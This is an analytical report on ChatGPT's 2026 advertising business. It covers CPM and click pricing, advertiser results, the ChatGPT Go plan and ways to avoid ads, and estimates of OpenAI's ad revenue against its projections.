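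Some companies in the pilot had already tried an early version of Ads Manager. Digiday's *A closer look at OpenAI's ads manager* found that the tool's reports contained only graphs of impressions and clicks. Even so, few ad businesses have offered a self-service tool so early. Meta, Twitter and Snapchat sold ads for years before offering self-service, while Google included it when it launched AdWords in 2000.

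Large companies often buy through intermediaries. Four big agency groups, Dentsu, Omnicom, Publicis and WPP, buy ChatGPT ads for their clients. Technology firms such as Adobe, Criteo and StackAdapt let advertisers manage budgets, bids and ads in software they already use. Hale (2026) reported in *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* that OpenAI had also opened ChatGPT to Amazon's advertisers. MediaPost's *Amazon Lets Advertisers Into ChatGPT Through OpenAI Partnership* (2026) gives Delta Vacations as an example.

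The newest intermediaries, Magnite and PubMatic, connect ad buyers with publishers selling ad space. OpenAI says they help fill unused ad space and fit the way advertisers already run their campaigns (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels*, 2026). OpenAI still decides which ads appear and where.

For companies that use Ads Manager directly, a daily budget is an average, not a cap. According to OpenAI's *Frequently asked questions*, a campaign can spend up to twice its daily budget in one day and up to seven times that budget from Sunday through Saturday. With a budget of $100 a day, HarborWest could spend $200 on Tuesday but no more than $700 that week. It could also set a fixed total for the whole campaign.

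### Why OpenAI started with impressions

Charging for impressions let OpenAI sell ads before it knew how people would respond to them. In May, OpenAI called this "a preliminary means to understand demand, delivery, and early performance".

To sell clicks efficiently, a platform has to predict how often people will click each ad. In February, OpenAI had no past clicks on ChatGPT ads to learn from. It had no live auction either, so it had to choose a price.

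OpenAI chose a starting price for ChatGPT ads that other newcomers had also tried. AdExchanger's *How ChatGPT Justifies Its CPMs; Is “Chatbot Ads” Its Own Specialty?* (2026) points out that Netflix and the AI search company Perplexity both charged about $60 per thousand impressions (CPM) when they began selling ads. Netflix's CPM fell to between $20 and $30 within a year, according to Digiday's *‘Everything is coming down’*.

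The first advertisers were therefore paying partly to help OpenAI learn what its ads were worth. Some were happy to do so. In AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate*, Monica Shukla of the agency Mile Marker said that clients saw "value in being early". Many advertisers have also received free credits from OpenAI. They have less reason to bid carefully with credits than with their own money, which may have pushed up prices for everyone else.

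### The arithmetic of impressions and clicks

One formula connects the two prices:

- Cost per click = CPM ÷ (1,000 × click-through rate)

At a $60 CPM, an advertiser pays 6 cents per impression. If 1 percent of impressions lead to a click, each click takes 100 impressions and costs $6. At Similarweb's average click-through rate of 0.68 percent, a click costs $8.82.

The table compares a $60 CPM with a price of $4 a click, for 100,000 impressions:

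| Click-through rate | Clicks | Advertiser's cost per click at a $60 CPM | OpenAI's revenue at a $60 CPM | OpenAI's revenue at $4 a click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | $12 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | $6 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| 1.5% | 1,500 | $4 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| 2% | 2,000 | $3 | $6,000 | $8,000 |

To earn as much as it did from a $60 CPM, OpenAI needs a click-through rate of 2 percent at $3 per click, or 1.2 percent at $5. If those prices are maximum bids, it needs a slightly higher rate, because the auction often charges the winner less than its maximum. All the click-through rates that advertisers have published are well below these levels.

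By mid-April, some advertisers were paying $25 per thousand impressions. OpenAI would earn the same from click pricing with a click-through rate of 0.83 percent at $3 a click, or 0.5 percent at $5. Similarweb's average falls between those two rates, so charging by the click probably cost OpenAI little revenue from those buyers.

Each way of charging divides the risk differently:

| OpenAI charges for | If nobody clicks | If people click but don't buy |
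|---|---|---|
| Impressions | The advertiser loses | The advertiser loses |
| Clicks | OpenAI loses | The advertiser loses |
| Clicks, in a campaign optimized for conversions | OpenAI loses | The advertiser loses, but OpenAI tries to find likely buyers |
| Conversions | OpenAI loses | OpenAI loses |

Advertisers running conversion-optimized campaigns pay for each click, even if nobody buys. Suppose HarborWest pays $4 a click and 2 percent of the people who click buy a fence panel. Each sale then costs it $200 in advertising. If OpenAI's system finds better prospects and the rate doubles to 4 percent, the advertising cost per sale falls to $100.

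OpenAI said in May that it was also working on charging for actions themselves. That would protect advertisers the most, but OpenAI would lose money whenever a shop had a bad website or high prices, and it would depend on advertisers to report their sales honestly. OpenAI's basic guide for advertisers describes billing only for impressions and valid clicks.

### How prices have moved

Prices fell quickly in the spring. In April, Jai Amin of the agency Jellyfish told Digiday that the base rate was still $60 but that he was seeing averages closer to $45. Another ad executive reported $25 to $35 for ads bought through Criteo, and Ad Age had heard of prices as low as $15. Even $25 was expensive compared with the averages Digiday cited for Google's display ads ($10.33), Instagram ($7.63), Facebook ($4.82) and TikTok ($3.02), though LinkedIn charged $39.19.

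Some advertisers could bid for clicks by then, at $3 to $5 each. OpenAI still recommends that range as a starting maximum bid, but it isn't an average price. Search Engine Journal's *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* found in September that advertisers were reporting costs from about $3 to $22 a click. Since August, many new campaigns have used automatic bidding by default, which doesn't guarantee a cost per click. An advertiser that wants a firm limit has to switch to manual bids.

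CPMs also seem to have recovered. In late August, AdExchanger put them at around $60 again and relayed an Adweek report that advertisers were objecting. More advertisers were competing by then, which would tend to raise prices. But the evidence for a recovery is limited to a few buyers' reports from April and August, and OpenAI hasn't published a price index.

The price of a click also varies by country. The company Synter spent $4,429 on ads in several countries, according to Search Engine Journal, and paid an average of $5.10 a click in the United Kingdom, $10.62 in the United States, $17.59 in Australia and $22.89 in New Zealand. The averages for Australia and New Zealand are less reliable because they are based on far fewer clicks.

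### What advertisers reported

In August, several agencies complained publicly that the ads performed poorly. In Localogy's *ChatGPT Ads* (2026), two marketers say that ChatGPT sends enough visitors, but that these visitors leave quickly and spend little. Peter Jaffray of Choice OMG, a Canadian agency, said in MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) that his small campaign in Ontario and Alberta brought real people but no interested buyers.

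These are the most detailed results that advertisers and agencies have shared:

| Advertiser or agency | Spending | Click-through rate | Cost per click | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostinger, a web-hosting company | Nearly $70,000 | Not given | Not given, but the CPM was above $65 | Some purchases and uneven traffic |
| A client of Common Thread Collective | $9,620 | 0.94% | $4.41 | $19,000 to $38,000 in attributed sales |
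| Floyd Blaikie's business-to-business campaign | About 7,000 Canadian dollars | 0.7% | $9.29 | Few suitable customers |
| A client of GrowthLine | $2,550 | 0.7% | $8.12 | One lead |
| Choice OMG | "Small" | 0.6% | Not given, but "inexpensive" | No buyers |

The two worst results are also two of the smallest tests. GrowthLine's client paid for 314 clicks and got one lead, a conversion rate of about 0.3 percent. (Localogy gives 0.03 percent, which must be an error.) One lead is too few to estimate the cost per lead reliably, and the average could plausibly have settled as low as $460 if the client had kept advertising. Choice OMG's result is also hard to interpret without the number of clicks. Even if 2 percent of clicks normally led to a sale, 100 clicks would bring no sales about 13 percent of the time.

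Blaikie's result is more informative because her team used software that identifies the companies behind visits to a website. It found 146 organizations behind 336 paid clicks. Only five of the organizations were the kind of customer she wanted, which she couldn't have learned from Ads Manager. ChatGPT's business plans have no ads, and SE Ranking's *How to advertise on ChatGPT* argues that this leaves companies that sell to other businesses with their least qualified prospects.

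Hüseyin Ograk, who runs pay-per-click advertising at Hostinger, was positive at first and reported that clicks cost no more than on Google Search. As spending rose, he became more worried about the click-through rate than about the high CPM. Hostinger's ads for specific uses did better than those with broad messages, which consistently performed poorly.

Common Thread Collective's client, an online shop with expensive products, had the best result. The agency estimated that each dollar of advertising brought in $3.30 to $6.80 in sales, depending on how it assigned credit. But $19,000 to $38,000 in sales on $9,620 of spending is only $2 to $4 per dollar. The agency's higher estimates would match the sales figures if those sales came from a single week, since 136,000 weekly impressions at the reported rate and price would have cost about $5,600. In that case, the estimates cover only one week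 of a campaign that ran for about a month.

Evan Engler, who buys ads at the same agency, also praised OpenAI's automatic bidding. He wrote that on the first day, one client's click-through rate rose by 108 percent, its CPM fell by 17 percent, and its cost per click was 19 percent below normal. Those figures can't all come from the same comparison, because the changes in click-through rate and CPM would together cut the cost per click by 60 percent.

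Other advertisers have found opportunities that may be temporary. Seer Interactive tracked prompts that mention a brand, such as requests to compare two products, and found that most had no ad. Its *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* describes a competitor's ad that began "Looking Beyond" and named the brand. The ad was cheap to place because the brand itself wasn't bidding. Search Engine Land reported that ads were about three times more likely than average to appear on prompts about Mother's Day, where Etsy, Nordstrom and flower shops were already visible.

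### The study of online shops

The best independent evidence on sales is an October working paper by Maximilian Kaiser of the Vienna University of Economics and Business and Christian Schulze of the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management. They used online shops' tracking data on nearly 10 billion visits between June 2025 and August 2026. In the United States, a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought in an average of $0.89, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*).

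Kaiser and Schulze then calculated that a shop should pay about $0.26 a click to get the same return from ChatGPT as from search ads. The largest ChatGPT ad account with public figures paid $1.72 a click, so at the average revenue per visit it would have made about 52 cents in sales for every dollar spent. At OpenAI's suggested bids of $3 to $5, sales would be 18 to 30 cents per dollar.

Individual advertisers' results can differ widely from the average, and a shop with expensive products could still make money. The study also probably misses people who clicked an ad, left and later returned by another route to buy, although the same is true of search ads. Its data end on August 22, before most advertisers had much time with conversion-optimized campaigns. One account's price is weak evidence of what others paid, but most prices reported by other advertisers were higher.

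Kaiser and Schulze also estimated that ChatGPT sent 6 to 8 percent fewer unpaid visits to shops when it began showing ads in a country. If some people now click an ad instead of a link in the answer, shops are paying for visits they used to get free.

### OpenAI's success stories

OpenAI has published much better results. In August, it cited an online shop that made three times what it spent on ads over 28 days. OpenAI's *Jotform builds a new discovery and acquisition playbook* reports that more than 10 percent of clicks led to a sign-up for Jotform, which makes online forms. Each sign-up cost about 30 percent less than one from search ads and 60 percent less than one from social media ads.

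OpenAI's *Stream turns developer questions into qualified pipeline* describes Stream, a company that sells chat and video tools to software developers. One of Stream's campaigns returned twice what it cost and did better than the company's other paid channels. More than 70 percent of clicks became visits to Stream's website. OpenAI presents this as a success, but up to 30 percent of clicks didn't register as visits. At $4 a click, a 70 percent rate would raise the price of a visit to $5.71.

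These examples don't contradict the complaints or the study, because OpenAI chose them and even a channel that loses money for most advertisers will work well for some. Jotform and Stream sell products that people might need while asking ChatGPT how to do a task, so they may be unusually well suited to advertising there. A sign-up is also easier to get than a sale.

OpenAI says in its FAQ that there are no performance benchmarks yet for any industry or type of campaign.

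### What advertisers couldn't measure

In the first months, advertisers could see impressions and clicks but not sales. Robert Webster, founder of the marketing consultancy TAU, told Digiday that "advertisers are taking OpenAI's word for it" until someone independent can check the value of an impression.

The purchase-reporting tools that OpenAI introduced in the spring solved part of this problem. Sebastian Bonnet of the Australian agency Impressive said in AdNews' *Advertisers say ChatGPT Ads have closed the measurement gap* that clients expected clear conversion data from Google and Meta, and that ChatGPT ads had been harder to sell without it. TechWyse's *OpenAI Adds oCPC Bidding, Product Carousels* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a connection to Triple Whale in August, which lets a shop compare ChatGPT with its other advertising.

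But several gaps remained in September:

- Competition. Advertisers couldn't see who else was bidding or how often they had lost an auction. If clicks became more expensive, they couldn't tell whether rivals had raised their bids or OpenAI had judged their ads less relevant.
- Several clients at once. Agencies had no single place to manage all their clients' campaigns, according to Scott Ensign of the agency Butler/Till.
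- Delayed sales. Someone who sees an ad for a design tool while writing a résumé might buy it weeks later. Rajeev Nair of the measurement company Lifesight told AdExchanger that his firm needed about six months of data to model such effects, and that until then advertisers would pay for ChatGPT out of "test" budgets.

The hardest thing to measure is how many sales the ads caused. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), published on October 5, announced more measurement partners. OpenAI and three of them, Haus, Measured and WorkMagic, are exploring experiments that compare different places. HarborWest could advertise in only half of its sales regions and compare orders there with orders in the other, similar half. If the half with ads placed 1,060 orders and the half without them placed 1,000, the ads probably caused about 60. If the ads cost $3,000, each extra order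 cost $50. Ads Manager might credit the same ads with 100 orders, at $30 each, because it would count some people who would have bought anyway.

Most of the results OpenAI released that day don't come from such experiments. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that WeightWatchers paid 15.3 percent less for each new customer credited to ChatGPT ads than its average for search ads, and that 93 percent of the visitors the ads sent to the bag maker Portland Leather were new. The first figure depends on how the software assigns credit, and the second counts visitors rather than buyers. *ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast* (Osmundson, 2026) therefore advises businesses to judge the ads by qualified leads and sales, not by cheap clicks.

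The exception was Dose, a wellness brand for which WorkMagic found a statistically significant increase in sales. New customers made 67 percent of the extra purchases. This is better evidence that the ads caused sales, but the increase may still have been too small to cover the cost of the ads.

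## ChatGPT Go and the price of avoiding ads

The main ways for a Go subscriber to avoid ads are to pay at least $20 a month for Plus or to move down to the free plan and switch ads off there, which means fewer messages and tools.

### From India to the rest of the world

OpenAI launched Go in India in August 2025 for ₹399 a month including tax, which Willison converted to about $4.40. OpenAI's release notes and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) give the later steps:

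| Date | Where Go became available | Countries so far |
|---|---|---|
| August 18, 2025 | India, at ₹399 a month | 1 |
| September 22, 2025 | Indonesia, at 75,000 rupiah a month | 2 |
| October 8, 2025 | 16 more countries | 18 |
| October 14, 2025 | 71 more countries | 89 |
| By mid-January 2026 | 82 more countries | 171 |
| January 16, 2026 | Everywhere else that has ChatGPT, including the United States at $8 a month | Not given |

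In November 2025, OpenAI began offering people in India a free year of Go. Anyone who accepted still had free months left in late August 2026, when Gupta (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* that ads were coming to both plans there. Many of the first Indian Go users to see ads were therefore probably not paying for the plan. Those who had paid since the launch had gone a full year without ads.

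OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a subscriber count for Go, though in January it called Go its fastest-growing plan. In December 2026 it announced more than 100 million paying subscribers across all its plans, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). The February figure of more than 50 million excluded business subscriptions, so the total may not have doubled since then.

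The December figure does set an upper limit on Go's share of users. Even if every subscriber were on Go, they would make up only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, so almost everyone who can see ads is on the free plan.

### What each plan includes

This was the position in November 2026, as far as OpenAI's own pages show it:

| | Free | Go | Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| US price per month | $0 | $8 | $20 |
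| Ads | Yes, unless the user accepts lower limits | Yes | No |
| Chat model | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |
| Everyday text chats | Unlimited | Unlimited | Subject to a usage allowance |
| Images and data analysis | Limited | Higher limits | At least Go's limits |
| Files per project (October 2025) | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Voice | Same limits as Go | Up to 3 hours a day with a smaller voice model | Up to 3 hours a day with the full voice model |
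| Scheduled tasks | Three at a time, each at most once a day | Yes | Yes, including tasks that start when, say, an email arrives |

OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?* and *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* still named an older model, GPT-5.6 Luna, although its release notes put the switch to GPT-6 in October.

OpenAI is also merging the Plus allowance for chats with the one for Work, its tool for longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Merges ChatGPT Chat and Work Into One Usage Meter* that the heaviest users may reach their limits sooner.

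Go offers much less of an advantage over Free than it did in January, when OpenAI promised Go subscribers ten times as many messages, file uploads and images as free users got. In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced unlimited text chats for both plans. Thurrott's *ChatGPT Free Users Can Now Enjoy Unlimited Text Chats* argued that this made the case for Go "less clear" and that the free version would probably be enough for most people.

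Free has improved in smaller ways too. In January its context window, the amount of text the model can process at once, was 16,000 tokens, half the size of Go's. By June, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed 27,000 tokens for Free. It still listed no scheduled tasks for free users, but they got them in August.

Go's remaining advantages are mostly more images, uploads and data analysis, and a longer memory. These might be worth $8 a month to someone who makes a lot of images, but they add little for someone who mainly types questions.

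### Ways to avoid ads

- Pay for Plus at $20 a month, or for Pro at $100, $200 or, since September, $500.
- Use an account on a Business, Enterprise or Edu plan, usually through an employer or school.
- Stay on Free and switch ads off, in return for lower limits.
- Use Temporary Chats, which have no ads on any plan.

Temporary Chats have become a more practical way to avoid ads, though OpenAI doesn't promote them for this purpose. Since August, users can let a temporary chat draw on ChatGPT's memory and save it afterward as a regular chat. They have to remember to start one each time, but this is the only option on the list that lets them keep using Go.

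According to OpenAI's help page, only Free users can give up messages to get rid of ads, and a Go subscriber who wants this option has to move down to Free first. Some press reports left this unclear. MacRumors (2026) mentioned the option without naming a plan. The headline of The Decoder's *ChatGPT now shows ads to free and Go users* continues "with opt-out cutting daily message limits", which readers could easily apply to both plans, though the article itself mentions the option only for free users.

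A free user can switch ads off like this:

1. Open Settings and select "Ads controls".
2. Select "Change plan to go ad-free".
3. Choose "Reduce message limits" and confirm.

OpenAI doesn't publish the reduced limit for people who turn off ads. It says only that they may reach their limits more often and may lose access to tools such as image generation and deep research. When they reach a limit, ChatGPT may show a banner with options to turn ads back on or upgrade.

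This trade probably got worse for users in August. In February, a free user who turned off ads gave up part of an already limited allowance, but now gives up unlimited text chats. A Go subscriber who switches to Free to avoid ads saves $8 a month but may lose image generation altogether, which could well be the reason they bought Go.

### Why put ads on a paid plan

One reason to show ads on Go is that they bring in extra money from people who pay relatively little. Another is that they can help OpenAI sell Plus.

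Economists use the term "versioning" for selling several versions of a product at different prices. A company usually can't tell how much each customer would pay, so it lets customers sort themselves by choosing a version. The cheap version has to attract people who would never buy the expensive one. But if it is too good, people who would have bought the expensive one will settle for it.

Suppose OpenAI has 10 heavy users and 30 light users. These invented figures are the most each person would pay per month:

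| | Plus | Go without ads | Go with ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy user | $24 | $14 | $10 |
| Light user | $10 | $9 | $8.50 |

Each person picks the plan whose value to them most exceeds its price. If Go has no ads, a heavy user gains $6 from Go and $4 from Plus, so all 40 people buy Go and OpenAI collects $320 a month. If Go has ads, a heavy user gains only $2 from Go and buys Plus instead. The light users stay on Go, and OpenAI collects $440 a month. The extra $120 is all subscription revenue and doesn't include any money from the ads.

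Ads can also reduce revenue. If each light user valued avoiding them at more than $1 a month, the light users would stop paying and OpenAI would collect only $200. Go is especially exposed to this risk because Free has the same ads, so nobody can avoid them by moving from Free to Go, even though avoiding ads is a common reason to upgrade from a free service.

OpenAI hasn't said that it put ads on Go to protect sales of Plus. In *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Go, ad tests*, Constellation Research asked in January whether Plus subscribers would switch to the cheaper plan. It suspected that many people would tolerate ads to save money, as streaming customers had. Subscription Insider's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Go Globally and Plans U.S. Ad Tests in ChatGPT* described Go as aimed at people who want more than Free but don't want to pay for Plus.

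### The comparison with streaming

Streaming services made it normal to pay for a subscription and still see ads. Netflix introduced a plan with ads in the United States in November 2022 for $6.99 a month, when its cheapest plan without ads cost $9.99. Amazon put ads on Prime Video in January 2024 and charged American members $2.99 a month to remove them. In both cases, customers could avoid ads for about $3 a month and get much the same service.

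To avoid ads, a Go subscriber has to pay $12 more for Plus. The $12 also buys a better model and more features, but someone who is happy with Go's model and only wants to remove the ads has to pay for those extras anyway.

Netflix also had no free plan with the same ads. Its customers could see that accepting ads got them a lower price. On ChatGPT, people who pay nothing and people who pay $8 get the same kind of ads, so only the extra features can justify the $8.

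### What the ads would have to earn

At US prices, a Go subscriber pays OpenAI $96 a year and a Plus subscriber pays $240. OpenAI would need $144 a year in ad revenue from a Go subscriber to bring in as much as it does from a Plus subscriber.

That would take 2,400 impressions a year at a CPM of $60, or between six and seven a day, and 5,760 a year at a CPM of $25, or about 16 a day. Few people are likely to see that many, since fewer than 20 percent of American users saw any ads on a given day in March.

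A more realistic target might be to add 10 percent to Go's revenue per subscriber, or $9.60 a year. This would take 160 impressions at the higher price and 384 at the lower one, or about three to seven a week. An active user in the United States could plausibly see that many.

The average across all users is much lower. OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate in August, divided among more than a billion weekly users, comes to about $1 per user a year. The average would be higher if it counted only people in countries with ads. An extra dollar a year would add about 1 percent to what a Go subscriber pays.

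If ads earn so little, their effect on subscriptions could easily matter more. Someone who moves from Go to Plus pays another $144 a year, as much as OpenAI would earn from showing ads to 144 Go subscribers at $1 each. If ads persuaded 0.7 percent of Go subscribers to upgrade, OpenAI would gain as much from the upgrades as from the ads. But if they drove about 1 percent to cancel, the lost subscriptions would offset the ad revenue. These figures leave out the cost of serving each subscriber, which is presumably higher on Plus.

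In India, Go brings in only about $53 per subscriber a year before tax. A dollar of ad revenue therefore adds proportionally nearly twice as much to that revenue, though advertisers probably pay less to reach people there.

### Paying customers and privacy

The announcement annoyed some people because they expect a paid subscription to be ad-free. IBTimes UK's *Paying to See Ads?* described the ads as a "catch" in the new plan, and TechRadar's *Your ChatGPT is about to get ads* (2026) called it unfortunate that Go subscribers would still see them.

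This objection is stronger in India than in the United States. OpenAI announced the ads on the day Go went on sale in the United States, so American customers could know what they were buying. The first Indian subscribers bought a plan without ads and learned a year later that it would have them.

OpenAI responds that ads support access by helping to pay for Free and Go, which need "significant infrastructure and ongoing investment", according to its launch post. This is a good argument for ads on Free, where most users bring in no other money. It is harder to assess for Go, because OpenAI hasn't published what Go costs to run or what it would charge for the plan without ads. OpenAI offered Go without ads for months, but it may have been losing money on the plan.

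The best evidence for OpenAI's argument is that free users got unlimited text chats in August, as the ad business was growing. But OpenAI didn't credit ads when it announced the change. It also introduced a new model for free users in the same announcement, and if that model is cheaper to run, it could explain the higher limits just as well.

The more serious objection is that people have to pay for privacy. Free and Go users who see ads can't fully stop OpenAI from using their chats to choose those ads, while Plus subscribers avoid this because they see no ads. Plus costs $144 a year more than Go, which is hardest to afford for people with the least money. Lurie and her colleagues found that simulated accounts representing lower-income users were also more likely to get ads.

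The ad-free option on Free partly answers this objection, since it costs no money. But users who choose it get fewer messages and tools, and OpenAI doesn't tell them in advance how many messages they will lose. Plus also gives less privacy than the objection might suggest. It keeps a person's chats out of ad selection, but OpenAI still processes those chats to generate replies. People on Free and Go can already stop OpenAI from training its models on their conversations at no extra charge.

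OpenAI could address much of the criticism by selling Go without ads for a few dollars more, as Netflix and Amazon did with their services. Some Plus subscribers would probably switch to that plan, which may be why OpenAI doesn't offer it.

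## OpenAI's costs and what the ads earn

By November 2026, nine months after they began, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of about $2 billion. That was very fast growth for an advertising business, but the ads made up only about 4 percent of OpenAI's revenue, and the company expected to burn $45 billion in cash that year. The ads recover some of the cost of serving free users but have so far made little difference to OpenAI's overall losses.

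### OpenAI's finances in January 2026

Press reports give two different figures for OpenAI's revenue in 2025. The Daily Upside relays a CNBC report, based on unnamed sources, that actual revenue for the year was $13.1 billion. Fortune (2026) cites Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, for an annualized figure of more than $20 billion, up from about $6 billion a year earlier. Both can be right, because an annualized figure projects a full year's revenue from a shorter period, and OpenAI was growing quickly.

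*ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, treats the $20 billion as money OpenAI took in during 2025, which overstates the year's revenue by about half. The article also cites an estimate that OpenAI spent more than $9 billion on computing that year. Using the lower revenue figure, computing alone consumed more than two-thirds of revenue. OpenAI burned roughly $8 billion in cash in 2025.

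OpenAI had committed to spend more than $1.4 trillion on AI infrastructure in the coming years, according to Fortune, but by February it was telling investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030. Part of that drop may come from the cutoff date, since the larger figure didn't have one. Even $600 billion averages $120 billion a year from 2026 through 2030, about nine times OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

Only about one ChatGPT user in eighteen was helping to cover OpenAI's costs by subscribing. ChatGPT had nearly 900 million weekly users at the start of the year and a little over 50 million consumer subscribers in February.

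Google was a dangerous competitor because it could fund a free chatbot from its advertising business, which earned $294.7 billion in 2025, while OpenAI had to keep raising money from investors. The Information also argued that OpenAI would leave the market for chatbot ads wide open to Google if it stayed out.

OpenAI could still raise money. The Daily Upside reported a $120 billion funding round that valued the company at $730 billion before the new money, with a stock-market listing possible as soon as 2026. Investors would want to know how OpenAI planned to make money from users who didn't pay. It had projected $110 billion in revenue from them through 2030, according to The Information, which presumed that the figure included shopping revenue as well as ads.

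### Why a free conversation costs money

Most internet services cost very little to run for one more person. A news site, for example, stores an article once and sends copies to a million readers. ChatGPT has to compute almost every reply afresh, one token at a time, and each token takes a huge number of calculations on expensive chips. Longer replies therefore cost more, and longer chats cost more because the model also has to process the earlier messages. OpenAI pays for the chips and electricity even when the user is on the free tier.

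Each extra free user adds to OpenAI's losses unless they bring in at least as much as they cost to serve. For example, if a free user cost $6 a year to serve and brought in $2 from ads (both figures are invented), another 100 million free users would add $400 million to OpenAI's annual loss, compared with $600 million without ads. The added loss would be smaller if some of those users later subscribed.

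OpenAI hasn't published the cost of serving a free user. Dividing the $9 billion estimate for computing in 2025 by 900 million weekly users gives $10 per user for the year. That is probably too high for a free user, because the estimate also covers training new models and serving subscribers and business customers.

Ad revenue per conversation is easier to estimate. Lurie and her colleagues got about three ads per hundred conversations on their simulated accounts. Three ads would earn OpenAI 7.5 cents at a CPM of $25, or 18 cents at $60. So even at the higher rate, ads would cover the average conversation only if it cost OpenAI less than about a fifth of a cent.

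Shopping questions earn far more. SE Ranking got ads on about 26 percent of its commercial prompts, and at the same prices a hundred such prompts would earn between 65 cents and $1.56. In effect, ads on shopping questions help pay for answers to questions about subjects such as the French Revolution.

The cost of serving a free user has probably changed since August, when the free plan got unlimited text chats and a new model, but it isn't clear whether it went up or down.

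### From $100 million to $3 billion

OpenAI has announced four run rates for its ads. Dividing each by 365 gives the daily sales behind it:

| Date in 2026 | Annualized run rate | Sales per day |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | Over $100 million | About $0.27 million |
| August 31 | $1 billion | $2.7 million |
| November, before the holiday season | $2 billion | $5.5 million |
| November 30 (Cyber Monday) | $3 billion | $8.2 million |

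Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026), published in April, correctly described the first figure, $100 million, as annual. It used the term "annual recurring revenue", which suits subscriptions better than ads because an advertiser can stop buying at any time. In May, however, Axios wrote that OpenAI had reportedly "banked" over $100 million in revenue after six weeks. That would be about $2.4 million a day, close to the rate OpenAI announced five months later as a tenfold increase.

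In August, OpenAI reported that advertisers outside the United States accounted for a growing share of revenue and that small and medium-sized businesses were now "a material share", but it gave neither percentage. MediaPost pointed out that, days earlier, agencies had been complaining on LinkedIn that the ads performed poorly. Revenue can grow quickly despite such complaints as long as new advertisers keep trying the ads.

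The two latest figures come from Friar, who spoke at an Axios (2026) summit in San Francisco on December 3. The most useful account of her remarks, *OpenAI gana millones con la publicidad de ChatGPT* (2026) from the Argentine business site iProUP, reports that the run rate rose from $2 billion to $3 billion in less than a month. According to the article, Friar explained that the higher figure was based on a single day's sales. She cautioned that Cyber Monday is an exceptional date and that it was too early to know whether the pace would last. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) gives the same figures and places the $2 billion before the holiday period.

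The $3 billion run rate implies that OpenAI sold about $8.2 million of ads on November 30, compared with about $5.5 million on a typical day a few weeks before. November 30 was Cyber Monday, one of the biggest online shopping days of the year. More people than usual ask ChatGPT what to buy that day, which gives OpenAI more places for ads, and shops bid more for them. Annualizing a slow day with $4.5 million in sales the same way would give a run rate of only $1.6 billion.

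OpenAI's budget rules could also have raised ad spending on Cyber Monday relative to the rest of the week. A campaign can exceed its daily budget but not its weekly limit, so an advertiser that spent double its daily budget that Monday may have had to spend less later in the week.

The $2 billion is a better guide to the size of the business. It averages less than $20,000 a year, or $55 a day, for each of the more than 100,000 advertisers OpenAI counted in October. Spending is surely very uneven, with a few large brands spending millions and many small businesses spending almost nothing.

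### What the ads will earn in 2026

OpenAI hasn't published its ad revenue for any full period, but the milestones allow a rough estimate. The table is based on the assumption that sales rose in a straight line between announcements, reached the $2 billion rate on November 15 and will stay at that rate until the end of the year.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Average sales per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
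| February 9 to March 26 | 45 | $0.14 million | $6 million |
| March 26 to August 31 | 158 | $1.5 million | $238 million |
| August 31 to November 15 | 76 | $4.1 million | $312 million |
| November 15 to December 31 | 46 | $5.5 million | $252 million |

That adds up to about $810 million. If every day from November 15 onward matched Cyber Monday, the total would be about $935 million. If sales grew slowly at first and then faster, as they often do in a new business, the total would be below $810 million.

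In either case, OpenAI will fall far short of the $2.5 billion in 2026 ad revenue that, according to Axios, it told investors to expect. On these assumptions, it had earned about $560 million by mid-November and would have needed another $1.9 billion in the last 46 days of the year. That is $42 million a day, about five times the figure for Cyber Monday.

In eMarketer's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*, published at the end of August, analyst Nate Elliot called the growth amazingly fast but already expected OpenAI to miss its goals "by a country mile", because it had only just reached a $1 billion run rate eight months into the year. OpenAI could claim to have passed $2.5 billion on Cyber Monday only by comparing one day's rate with a whole year's revenue.

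The research firm AdClarity, cited by iProUP, calculated that advertisers spent $70.7 million on ChatGPT ads in October. That is less than the $83 million a month implied by OpenAI's August run rate, and well below the straight-line estimate of about $135 million for October. The gap could mean that even $810 million is too high, but iProUP notes that AdClarity's figure doesn't represent OpenAI's worldwide revenue, so the two may not conflict.

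### What $100 billion would take

The target for 2026 was the first step in a much steeper plan, which Axios reported in April:

| Year | Projected ad revenue | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.5 billion | – |
| 2027 | $11 billion | 4.4 times |
| 2028 | $25 billion | 2.3 times |
| 2029 | $53 billion | 2.1 times |
| 2030 | $100 billion | 1.9 times |

These add up to $191.5 billion. The older projection that The Information cited in January was $110 billion through 2030 for all revenue from nonpaying users. OpenAI seems to have become much more ambitious about ads around the time it started selling them, when it had hardly any results to go on.

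Missing the first target makes the second harder to reach. Ad revenue would have to multiply by 4.4 to go from $2.5 billion to $11 billion in 2027, and by nearly 14 to get there from $810 million.

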